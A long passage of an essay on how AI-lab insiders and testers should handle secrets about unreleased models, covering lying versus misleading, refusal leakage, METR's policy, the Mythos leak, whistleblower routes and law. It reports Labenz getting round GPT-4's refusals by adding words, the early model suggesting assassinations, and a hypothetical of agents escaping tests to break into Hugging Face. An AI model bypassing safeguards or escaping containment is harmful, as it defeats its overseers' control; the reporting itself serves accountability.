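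People may also disagree about who can act. An engineer may think that ordinary people can do nothing about a model's faults, while a campaigner may answer that they can vote, protest or stop buying the product. Bostrom leaves a similar disagreement open. He says one reasonable response to dangerous knowledge is to think harder about which research society should encourage or impede. The opposite response is to accept that some truths do harm but remain committed to free inquiry because it does more good overall. He thinks the best way to handle an information hazard is, in many cases, to carry on as if it did not exist.

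### The danger of convenient exceptions

A person who wants to talk can usually persuade themselves that they have found an exception. They may resent a manager, enjoy a journalist's attention or want credit for a discovery. Bostrom warns that convenient exceptions could weaken norms of truthful reporting, and the same is true of keeping promises. If testers stay silent only until they personally think it important to speak, a developer can rely on their promises no further than it trusts their judgement, which is a good reason to keep exceptions narrow.

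Silence can be just as convenient, since an employee with shares worth millions has a strong motive to decide that a fault is not serious. Bok writes in *Secrets* that arguments for professional secrecy also serve as "rationalizations that shield practices from scrutiny". She puts the burden of proof on professionals who want to depart from ordinary moral rules, including by keeping secrets that put others at risk.

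A confidentiality rule without exceptions also harms people. Bok describes a lawyer whose client admits that he cannot stop sexually abusing his small children but still wants to sue for custody of them. A lawyer who must keep every confidence has to leave the children in danger. Defenders of such a rule may reply that it leads more clients to confess, and that their lawyers can then persuade some of them to stop. Bok answers that they need to show that this benefit exists and outweighs the harm. People who want absolute secrecy about unreleased models should have to show the same about its benefits.

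A few habits make self-deception less likely. The person can write down their answers to the five questions before telling anyone, including what they would gain by speaking and by staying quiet. They can consult a colleague who already knows the secret and has nothing to gain from it. They can also ask whether they would accept the same reasoning from someone whose politics they dislike. Conjecture gives the example of an employee who meets someone at a social event with an idea close to a secret project and fears they may never meet again. It tells the employee to go through the normal process anyway, which is sensible when only a good conversation is at risk. When people are in immediate danger, there may be no time for a long process, and telling the smallest group that can help becomes more important. Mistakes are easier to correct within a small group, since an engineer who wrongly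 alarms a director may cause only an awkward meeting but cannot take back a dangerous method she has posted online.

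## Answering a direct question about an unreleased model

A friend, journalist, researcher or official may ask an insider whether the company has a better model than those it has released. If it does, an insider who wants to keep the secret can lie and say no, say something true but misleading, change the subject, or openly refuse to answer. An open refusal is honest, but it can reveal the secret almost as surely as a yes, unless the insider also refuses when there is nothing to hide.

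### Lying, misleading and withholding

Philosophers do not agree on a single definition of lying. The traditional one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is making a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending them to believe that it is true. Because the definition depends on the speaker's belief, an engineer who says "we have nothing better" while believing that her company has a better model has lied, even if her colleagues abandoned that model that morning and her words are true. If the model is still available, a colleague who says the same thing because nobody told him about it is wrong but has not lied.

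Misleading someone with a true statement is sometimes called paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary if she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. "I was using the public version all morning" misleads in the same way if the speaker spent the afternoon with the unreleased model. Some philosophers count this as lying. Bok, quoted above on secrecy, defined a lie in an earlier book as any intentionally deceptive statement.

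Under the traditional definition of lying, nobody can lie by saying nothing, unless people have agreed to treat silence as an answer. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a California court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a "no", which made him guilty of perjury. An insider should therefore be careful if the chair of a meeting asks people to raise their hands if they know of a stronger model.

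Withholding information can also deceive without being a lie. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin's view that deliberate withholding is deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. Someone who changes the subject may mislead a friend this way, because the friend may conclude that the question was too dull to answer. An open refusal avoids this problem because the friend knows that an answer is missing.

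### Whether a misleading truth is better than a lie

Many people feel that a misleading truth is less bad than a lie. Philosophers test this feeling with the case of a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows he has since been killed. The doctor can say "He's fine", which is a lie, or "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true but misleading.

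Jennifer Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that, all else being equal, the second answer is morally no better than the first. She allows for special contexts, and Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, a review of her book on the subject, mentions the witness box as one. *Better lie*, a reply in the same debate, argues that misleading is generally worse because it abuses more of the listener's trust. Someone who misleads needs the listener not only to accept what was said, as a liar does, but also to work out in good faith what the speaker seemed to mean.

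Sam Berstler defends the ordinary view. As Viebahn summarises her argument, liars act unfairly towards everyone else who uses the language, while people who only mislead do not. Viebahn replies that some lies lack this unfairness, that fairness is not the only moral difference between lying and misleading, and that her account may not match most people's intuitions.

None of these philosophers gives an insider much of an excuse to mislead. A carefully chosen truth leaves a friend with the same false belief as a lie would, and the friend may sign the same bad contract because of it. Saul's conclusion is about people who feel they need to deceive someone, and an insider seldom needs to, because they can refuse to answer.

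### Why occasional refusals leak

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is using a much stronger model internally. She asks an employee, who always refuses to answer if the model exists. If it doesn't exist, he usually says so, and refuses only 10% of the time, perhaps because he is busy. In 100 such situations the model exists in 30, and he refuses in all 30. It doesn't exist in the other 70, and he refuses in 7 of them. He therefore refuses 37 times, and the model exists in 30 of those cases:

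P(model exists, given a refusal) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.30 / 0.37 ≈ 81%

He has told her nothing about the model, yet her estimate of the chance that it exists has risen from 30% to 81%. If he always refuses, whether or not the model exists, the calculation becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70), and her estimate stays at 30%.

Refusing somewhat more often when there is no model only partly solves the problem. If the employee refuses half the time in that case, a refusal raises the journalist's estimate of the chance that a model exists to 46%. Even if he refuses 90% of the time, it raises her estimate to 32%. Colleagues also have to follow the same rule. If she asks two employees who each behave as in the first example, independently, and both refuse, she can be about 98% sure that there is a model.

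An employee who says "no, nothing" in January and refuses to answer in March has more or less revealed that a model exists. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, gives public bodies the same warning about freedom of information requests. Its *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information* quotes a tribunal, which pointed out that if a public body denies holding information once and doesn't deny it the next time, the later requester will draw "the obvious conclusion". The Isle of Man Government's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2017) tells officials that a refusal after an earlier "not held" may suggest that they now have the information.

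American companies have had this trouble with mergers. Before a merger in 1978, Basic Inc. publicly denied that it was in talks. Ten years later, the Supreme Court ruled that investors may win damages for such false denials, but suggested that directors could avoid liability by refusing to comment, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The newspaper's editorial, *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden*, warned that people would probably take even a "no comment" as confirmation. The court accepted in a footnote that "no comment" may amount to an admission if a company truthfully denies rumours when there are no talks and refuses to comment when there are. An executive at a publicly traded AI company could run a similar legal risk by falsely denying that the company has a better model.

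The calculation assumes that the journalist knows how the employee behaves. If he always refuses but she thinks he refuses selectively, her estimate will still rise to 81%, even though his refusal isn't evidence of anything. It therefore helps to explain the rule when refusing, and it is even better to have explained it months earlier.

### What it costs to refuse every time

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could apply such a rule to their whole life. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), he imagines having spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller from the police. If a friend casually asks what he was doing, "I can't confirm or deny that" will sound very suspicious unless he gives the same reply after every ordinary evening at home. He calls the practice "Glomarization", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The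 CIA would neither confirm nor deny having records about the ship.

Yudkowsky thinks consistently refusing to answer works for a narrow subject if listeners can understand the reason for it. His examples are which submarines carry nuclear weapons and whether he wrote a particular anonymous book. Unreleased models are a similar case. An employee can decline to discuss whether they exist, what they can do and when they will come out, while still talking normally about released models and everything else.

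A friend may still take the refusal as a sign of distrust. Yudkowsky cites seven experiments with 3,883 people, in which speakers often thought that leaving something out was more ethical than telling a kind lie, while the people on the receiving end often thought the opposite. Those lies were meant to help the listener, whereas an insider's silence mostly helps an employer, so a friend has little reason to be grateful for it.

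Refusing to confirm or deny is most annoying when the true answer is no. A staff member who has never seen an unreleased model must sound as secretive as one who uses it daily, which can seem self-important, and a company that follows the rule can't deny a false rumour. The ICO describes an extreme case in which someone asked whether the Mayor of London had an official car and how much it cost. The Greater London Authority would neither confirm nor deny that it held the information, because the answer might help someone planning an attack, and the ICO agreed. But the ICO also says that public bodies should be able to say in most cases whether they hold information. An insider should likewise refuse only when a bare yes or no would reveal something, though refusing doesn't settle whether the information ought to be public.

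A friend who gets a refusal may ask, "Would you tell me if there were nothing?" The insider can honestly answer, "No, you'd get exactly this answer." This follows Yudkowsky's main proposal, that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and completely honest about the circumstances in which they would lie or mislead. He adds that nobody should use questions about a person's honesty to extract the secret. If the friend then asks how the insider would behave if the model were coming out in March, the insider should go back to the standard answer.

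Yudkowsky also suggests an odd defence for people being questioned. They can announce that they may be drawing a random number and that, if it is zero, they will act more evasively than usual even if they have nothing to hide. With a number from 0 to 9, this would happen 10% of the time, as in the example above, so a refusal would still bring the journalist's estimate to 81%. For unreleased models, refusing every time is simpler and safer.

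Critics of Yudkowsky's approach think he puts too much weight on avoiding literal falsehoods. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* objects that ordinary language is so ambiguous that a person can mislead without saying anything false. This is a good objection in the case of an insider, because nearly all the answers an insider would be tempted to give are true.

### METR's confidentiality policy

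METR needs rules for these conversations because its staff test unreleased models from competing companies. It described its policy in February 2026.

METR's six confidentiality levels cover its funding, policy work and relations with developers as well as the models. With these levels, staff don't have to judge each fact in the middle of a conversation. The names of documents and chat channels start with the level, so nobody has to remember it. The strictest rules apply to an unreleased model's capabilities, its developer and the timing of METR's tests. METR shares its own methods and test tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work, so staff still have something they can discuss.

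Staff use a model's animal codename even when both people in the conversation know which model it is, and say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. They do this because someone else may be listening, and because a person who uses the real name in private will eventually use it where others can hear. The animal is random, so the codename doesn't hint at the developer as a more descriptive name might.

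New employees practise METR's standard responses to sensitive questions in one-to-one training, with a colleague playing the questioner in a realistic setting. With enough practice, they can give a response in the same way whether or not there is something to hide. Someone who has to improvise may hesitate only when there is, which reveals as much as a selective refusal.

One of the easy mistakes METR lists is confirming that it does not have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". Suppose outsiders know that METR is testing one unreleased model, and think it equally likely to come from any of four developers. If an employee truthfully rules out one developer, the chance for each of the others rises from 25% to 33%. Ruling out another raises it to 50%, and a third denial identifies the developer.

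METR also restricts comparisons between companies. Staff may make specific points, such as that a company's safety policy lacks a part METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. They must base any comment on public information and say so. METR asks them not to claim, outside official communications, that a company has no model close to some level of ability, or that no company's models can do a certain task. Such claims cover unreleased models as well as public ones, so listeners will reasonably assume they draw on inside information. If a researcher repeatedly makes such a claim and then stops, listeners can also infer that something has changed.

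Information can leak without anyone telling an outsider. METR warns about meeting names on the screens outside its rooms, poor soundproofing, and forecasts on public prediction markets about matters staff may have inside knowledge of. Staff use a dedicated chat channel to report possible lapses, and METR reviews near misses as well as actual slips. It also publicly thanks staff who handle secrets carefully, which probably makes them more willing to admit mistakes.

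This policy is well designed, though METR has not published the log of slips that would show how well it works. The policy can also leave other people misinformed, because a METR researcher who hears a confident but false claim about what the best models can do may know it is wrong and still be unable to correct it.

### Three invented exchanges

The people and conversations here are invented. In each conversation, someone asks an insider a fair question that is easy to answer badly.

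Ruth works for an AI company and spent the afternoon using an unreleased model. Her friend Owen is about to sign a two-year contract for the public one and asks if the company has a better one internally. A poor answer would be "I use the same version as you for most of my work." That may be true, but Ruth would be saying it to mislead him. "I wouldn't sign anything this week" is also poor, because it reveals the secret. A better answer is "I never talk about models we haven't released, and I'd say that if we had nothing. But AI companies replace their models all the time, so I'd want a contract I could get out of." This advice is based on public facts, but it is safe only if Ruth would give it to any customer in any month. If she saved it for the weeks before a launch, it would hint that a launch was coming.

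Colin tests models for a non-profit. A journalist has heard that his team has an unreleased model and begins naming developers. "Well, it isn't OpenAI" would be a poor answer, though Colin might think it harmless because it is true. He could instead say: "Our website lists the developers we've worked with. I don't say whether we have anything unreleased at the moment, from any of them." He should repeat this for every name, including the ones that are obviously wrong, even if he sounds like a machine.

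Ines, an engineer at an AI company, is debating in public whether AI progress has stalled. She is sure that it hasn't, mostly because of test results she saw on Monday. When her opponent asks why she is so confident, she could say, "I work for a developer and own shares in it. I may know things I can't discuss, and I say that at every debate, whatever I know. So please ignore how sure I sound and judge the public evidence, which I think supports me for these reasons." She then has to argue from the public evidence alone. "If you'd seen what I've seen, you wouldn't ask" would be a worse answer, because it reveals roughly what the results were and gives the audience nothing to check. Citing public charts as if they were her whole reason would also be worse, because it would mislead people about why she believes it.

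Ines can reveal what she knows just by how confident she is. If the public evidence supports a 50% chance that models will pass some test by June and she says 90%, anyone who knows her job can guess why. She can say "on the published results alone, I'd put it at about half", which is true and plainly not a full statement of what she believes. She can also decline to give a number, provided she always declines.

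Ines would be in a harder position if the secret results showed that progress really had slowed. She could still describe the public evidence accurately, but if she argued that there had been no slowdown, she would be trying to persuade the audience of something she no longer believed. Withdrawing from the debate at the last minute might reveal as much as an admission. Staff who often see such results are therefore better off deciding in advance which subjects they will debate, and avoiding the others whether the results are good or bad.

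A question from a government official needs more care than one from a friend. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly give a federal official a materially false answer on a matter within the government's jurisdiction, even when the speaker is not under oath. An employee asked informally can say they are not the right person to answer and pass the question to whoever briefs the government for the company. If the official has a legal power to demand an answer, the employee needs a lawyer, because the standard refusal may no longer be enough.

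### Hints and jokes by insiders

On 26 September 2023 Sam Altman wrote on r/singularity, a Reddit forum about machines overtaking human intelligence, that "AGI has been achieved internally". The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'* reports that he then edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that nobody would announce artificial general intelligence in a Reddit comment. *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, a newsletter article from that time, traces the sentence to a post eight days earlier by an anonymous account called "Jimmy Apples".

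On the traditional definition, a joke can be a lie only if the speaker intends someone to believe it. A con artist in a cheap bar is lying, for example, if he says "Yeah, I'm a billionaire, that's why I'm here", hoping that his victim will think he is a rich man in disguise. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* says that one mark of a clear lie is that the speaker assures others, openly or by implication, that the statement is true. A Reddit comment offers much less assurance than an interview would, and nothing suggests that Altman meant to fool anyone for long.

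The joke was still a bad idea, because Altman was one of the few people who would have known if the rumour were true. It drew far more attention to an anonymous claim. The first press reports of Q*, the research behind o1, came about two months later, so people looking back could easily take the comment for a hint. It would have read the same if OpenAI had found nothing. Also, if staff joke about secret breakthroughs when there are none and go quiet once there is one, their silence has the same effect as a selective refusal.

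Something similar happened in January 2025, with more of the staff involved. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI employees had been posting teasers about the company's new reasoning models, and that some readers concluded it had secretly built AGI. The writer Gwern Branwen thought the employees' sudden, almost euphoric optimism might come from watching the models improve so fast, and suggested that OpenAI might have reached the point where AI could take over AI research. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, complained about "vague AI hype" and said plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Altman told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold and wrote that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it".

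Altman's clear denial did more to correct the rumour than a refusal would have, but it had the drawback that the British tribunal described. If he declines to answer the same question in another year, people will remember that he once said no. A chief executive may decide that stopping a false rumour is worth this drawback, especially since a denial about something as broad as AGI reveals little about any one model. Ordinary employees usually have no authority to decide that. They would also have had less to correct if they had left the teasers to the company's official announcements.

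A hint is a poor compromise between telling and refusing. The insider breaks their promise if the listener understands the hint, and misleads the listener who misunderstands it. The insider can also later deny meaning anything by it, so nobody can hold them to what they said.

### What Anthropic said after the Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026, a Fortune journalist who had Anthropic's drafts about Mythos, an unreleased model, asked the company about them. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the drafts were accessible without a login. Two outside security researchers had found and reviewed them.

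A denial would have been a lie, and the documents would have exposed it within hours. Refusing to confirm or deny the model's existence was possible, but would have protected little. If Fortune's readers were already 98% sure that it existed, a refusal would have left them at least that sure.

Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, according to Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026). The company said it was developing a general-purpose model "with meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and testing it with a small group of customers. It called the model "a step change" and the most capable it had built, and said it was being deliberate about the release because of the model's strength. It blamed "human error" for the leak and described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data or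 its core systems.

The drafts went much further. They described the model as fully trained, very expensive to run, and far ahead of any other at attacking computer systems. They also predicted a wave of models that would find and exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The Decoder reported that there were two versions of the post, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara. Somebody had forgotten to change the subtitle of the Capybara version, which still said Mythos, so outsiders could work out without an insider's help that both names belonged to one model.

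The company was right to confirm the model, because it would have been silly to keep refusing once the drafts were out. Doing so also need not weaken later refusals. If a company comments on an unreleased model only after its own documents have become public, outsiders will learn nothing new from its silence about other models.

The wording is easier to criticise. "Step change" was Anthropic's own assessment of its product, and readers had no test results to check it against until 7 April. "Meaningful advances in cybersecurity" was a mild description, given that Anthropic had warned of unprecedented risks in its drafts about the model. Someone who read only the statement would have learned how good Anthropic thought the model was, but much less about why the company was worried. Anthropic withheld information but did not lie, and it probably misled few people, since Fortune printed the warnings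 in the same article. Anthropic could have avoided the imbalance by saying only that the drafts described a real model, that it was testing the model with a few customers, and that it would publish the results later.

The statement did not free Anthropic's staff to say more. If a friend asked an employee the next day whether the model was really that good, the employee could repeat the statement or send a link to the article. Even "just wait" would have added to what the company had said, because the employee might have been using the model for a month by then.

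## Raising a safety concern learned from early access

An insider who rightly keeps an unreleased model secret from friends and journalists may still need to tell somebody if the model is dangerous. The usual choices, from least to most public, are a manager, an internal safety channel, the board, a regulator, a legislator and the press. The insider should normally start with the smallest group able to fix the problem and go further only if that group fails or can't be trusted, though they can skip steps in an emergency.

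### From a manager to the press

**A manager or project contact** can usually act fastest. They can stop a test, shut off a model, or explain that another team has already fixed the fault. They normally know about the model, so telling them doesn't breach confidentiality. An employee can reasonably take the concern to someone else if the manager gives no proper answer by an agreed date, caused the problem, or tells the employee to stop putting it in writing. The wait may be only a few hours if a model is attacking other people's computers, or several weeks if the concern is a weak plan for next year's release.

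**An internal safety channel** is a hotline or team separate from the project. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to let their safety staff report anonymously. The company must update the employee who reported every month and brief its officers and directors on these reports every quarter. Using the channel creates a record and reaches people who are not trying to meet a launch date. But anonymity is weak on a small project. If only eight people know that a model deceived its testers, a manager can probably guess who reported it. An employee has reason to report elsewhere if the monthly updates show no progress, or if whoever runs the channel answers to the person responsible for the problem.

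**The board** can delay a release, order an outside investigation or dismiss the chief executive. A report to a director stays inside the company, so it is easier to defend than a report to an outsider. But directors may simply ask the executives whether the complaint is true. An employee can make this less likely by offering to demonstrate the fault. Reporting outside the company is justified if the board questions only the people the complaint is about, or if the harm will happen before the board acts.

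**A regulator** can demand documents and impose penalties, and can usually keep a company's secrets while it investigates. In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53. The SEC handles false statements to investors. The European Union's AI Office has had an encrypted tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. An employee can go to a regulator without waiting for the company if the company is hiding a failure from the people it harmed, or if warning the company would give it time to destroy evidence.

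**A legislator** can question executives in public and change the law. Going to one makes more sense when no regulator has the power to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members have also joined a new AI safety caucus that intends to assess the causes of such incidents. But a single member cannot issue a subpoena, and nobody can sue a member for revealing a secret in a speech in the chamber. An employee should therefore begin with a general description and ask how the office would handle the details.

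**The press** can warn people whom nobody else has warned. Sources who use this route have the least legal protection, since American whistleblower laws rarely cover a private employee who talks to a reporter. A journalist who promises not to name a source still can't stop the company from working out who it was. Going to the press is easiest to justify when the danger is serious, the confidential routes have failed or are plainly useless, and the public could act on the information.

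An employee can consult a lawyer in confidence at any stage, and should do so before raising a concern outside the company.

### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

The fullest account of an outside tester trying these routes comes from the tester, Nathan Labenz. He gave it in November 2023, in his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and in a podcast that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, later rebroadcast with an interview. He has not named the other people involved, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered him publicly.

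In August 2022 Labenz worked at Waymark, a small company that makes video adverts with AI. OpenAI valued Waymark's feedback and gave it a preview of the model later called GPT-4. Within days he preferred the model to a search engine, and even to seeing a doctor. When an OpenAI employee asked him whether the model might be useful for knowledge work, he concluded that the company did not understand how powerful the model was. He asked to join any safety review, and OpenAI added him to its red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave.

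Labenz then tested GPT-4 for two months, working 80 hours a week without pay. He estimates there were about 30 testers, only half of them active. (Murgia's figure of about 50 covers a longer period.) The first version had no working safeguards. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. It refused the most obvious ones, but he got around the refusals within minutes by adding a few words. An OpenAI employee told him they couldn't reproduce the problem, so he sent screenshots.

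Labenz asked the project team what conditions the model had to meet before release, and how OpenAI would control stronger models if it could not control this one. The team told him there was a plan but they could not discuss it. He was right to ask them first. OpenAI had good reason to keep its launch date and training methods from testers, but a rival probably could not have used the knowledge of whether any release conditions existed.

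He then warned the team that he felt obliged to tell someone more senior. As he remembers it, they replied that he had to do what he had to do. He was fair to warn them, but their reply didn't give him permission, so he should have asked in writing whom he was allowed to approach.

Next he spoke privately to a few friends in AI safety, who had heard only rumours about GPT-4, and told them what it could do. This was his weakest step. He needed advice on where to take a concern, but he could have got it from a lawyer, or from the same friends without describing the model. He had also bent a rule against running benchmarks by typing in the questions one at a time, which gave him a better idea of how GPT-4 compared with other models. In his defence, OpenAI had offered him no other route, and his friends gave him good advice, which was to go to OpenAI's board and not to make the matter public.

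The OpenAI board member Labenz reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but had not used it. The director was confident of getting access if they wanted it. Labenz, a customer, had been using the model for two months. He urged the director to try it and find out whether OpenAI's safeguards were keeping up with its abilities. This was a sensible request to the right person, because a director who may have to decide whether a model is safe should spend an afternoon using it.

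Another red team member whom Labenz had consulted reported him to OpenAI. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a capable model would speed up the race between companies. OpenAI staff invited Labenz to a video call, told him they had heard he was talking to people outside the company, and ended his access. The director then wrote that they had learned he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that they would handle the matter internally.

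OpenAI was entitled to object to the tester's conversations with his friends. But it removed a very active tester soon after he had gone to a director, and other testers could easily have concluded that they would lose their access if they reported a concern. The director's response is harder to defend, because it let the team the tester had complained about judge his trustworthiness, which had no bearing on whether the safeguards worked. The director could have checked the safeguards by typing in one of the tester's prompts.

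Labenz considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but decided to think first. This was reasonable because he did not believe that GPT-4 itself could cause a catastrophe, and had told OpenAI that he supported its launch. He was worried about the next model. The director had promised to keep looking into safety, and Labenz could still speak publicly later. Waiting would have been much harder to justify if he had expected GPT-4 to kill people on its release.

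Labenz changed his mind after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one he had tested. He tried his old prompts on it and found the safeguards much better. He concluded that he had seen an early stage of a longer process, and that OpenAI was sensibly trying out its controls on a weaker model. He told the company that keeping testers so badly informed could radicalise some of them, and staff replied that they would do some things differently.

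Labenz only partly changed his mind. One prompt he had reported had the model play a criminal who tricks people into giving away personal information. It kept working on GPT-4 for about a year, until a new version refused the most blatant wording but still followed a subtler one. He had been too pessimistic about how quickly the safeguards would improve, but he was right that OpenAI had left a known fault unfixed.

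The nearest thing to the board's version comes from Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes lying to it. She also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Toner's account fits Labenz's impression that the board was badly informed, but it does not confirm his story. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Labenz for 80,000 Hours, cautioned that nearly everyone involved in Altman's dismissal denied that a particular safety dispute had caused it. Labenz himself doubts that his complaint did more than start the board thinking.

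### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, all current or former OpenAI staff, did not give their names. The letter argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were legal. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

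1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away pay that a person has already earned.
2. The company will set up an anonymous process, whose anonymity people can verify, for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
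4. The company will not retaliate against current and former staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle dealt with agreements like the one OpenAI had used for departing staff. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) credits the letter with ending those terms, but OpenAI had dropped them the month before. The second principle has had the most visible success, because SB 53 now requires something similar, though only for reports inside the company.

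The fourth is the most controversial. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. A company could object that the letter does not specify who decides whether the process has failed, so an impatient employee could declare failure after a week and publish a training method. The signatories could reply that a company would never admit failure if it made the decision itself. A fixed period for a response, perhaps 30 days and less in an emergency, would answer much of the objection.

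The letter also covers only current and former staff, so a company could adopt all four principles and still remove a tester in Labenz's position. In his essay, Labenz asks for a rule that companies can't cut off red teams for reporting concerns.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal law specifically to protect AI whistleblowers. Whether an American can safely report a concern depends on the state, the subject of the concern and who receives the report.

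**California's SB 53** protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the high threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

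The definition of an employee is just as restrictive. It excludes outside testers and may exclude a software engineer who notices a danger. The protection for reporting breaches of SB 53 is still useful, because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. A practice that would otherwise be lawful can therefore become a breach if the company promised not to do it. California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government or to a manager who can investigate it.

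The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives any individual, including an outside tester, **immunity from trade-secret liability** for telling a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court papers filed under seal. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, or reports to foreign officials, such as those of the European Union. It also does not clearly prevent the company from suing for breach of contract.

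**Securities law** protects some reports that a company has misled its investors. Wilson and colleagues report that in July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements required them to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint also argued that breaking public commitments on safety could be fraud against investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by this reasoning, employees of a company that made no such commitments would have no fraud of this kind to report. Anthropic's listing in November has helped its employees, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

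**In the EU**, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, former employees, self-employed workers and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so it should cover many outside testers. Those it protects may report a breach to an authority without telling the company first. They may also go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they have good reason to think the breach is an obvious or imminent danger to the public. The directive counts acts that defeat the purpose of a law as breaches, and the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, so some dangerous practices that are legal in America would count as breaches. But the directive takes effect through national laws, and an engineer in San Francisco may be unable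 to rely on any of them.

Britain's whistleblower law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even when nobody has broken the law. It covers workers at Google DeepMind in London.

| Law | Does it cover outside testers? | Does it cover a lawful but dangerous practice? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
| US trade-secret immunity | Yes | No |
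| New York labour law | Individual contractors, but probably not unpaid testers | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific |
| EU whistleblower directive | Often | Sometimes, if it defeats the purpose of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Independent contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents would escape their test and break into Hugging Face. They think it's unclear whether current law would have protected that employee for warning the government. The answer would depend partly on the person's job and location, which have little to do with the danger. An OpenAI safety researcher in San Francisco would have needed to believe that the damage could reach SB 53's threshold, or that OpenAI was breaking its own framework. A colleague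 in the New York office would have needed to show only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to the public. An outside tester in California would have had very little protection from losing access.

### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would remove most of these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and 22 groups later backed it in a letter, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could report inside the company or to the federal government.

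The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. Opponents could fairly answer that nobody knows how courts would apply the phrase to a model that might do something terrible in two years. A vague forecast would probably not meet the standard, but a report that a specific model had twice escaped from a test system would have a good chance.

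Sources differ on whether the bill covers independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists them among the people covered. Sayidali and colleagues attribute this coverage instead to a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed to the annual defence bill in June 2026. It is unclear from either source whether an unpaid tester, or the staff of a non-profit such as METR, would count as a contractor.

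The bill was still pending at the start of December. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

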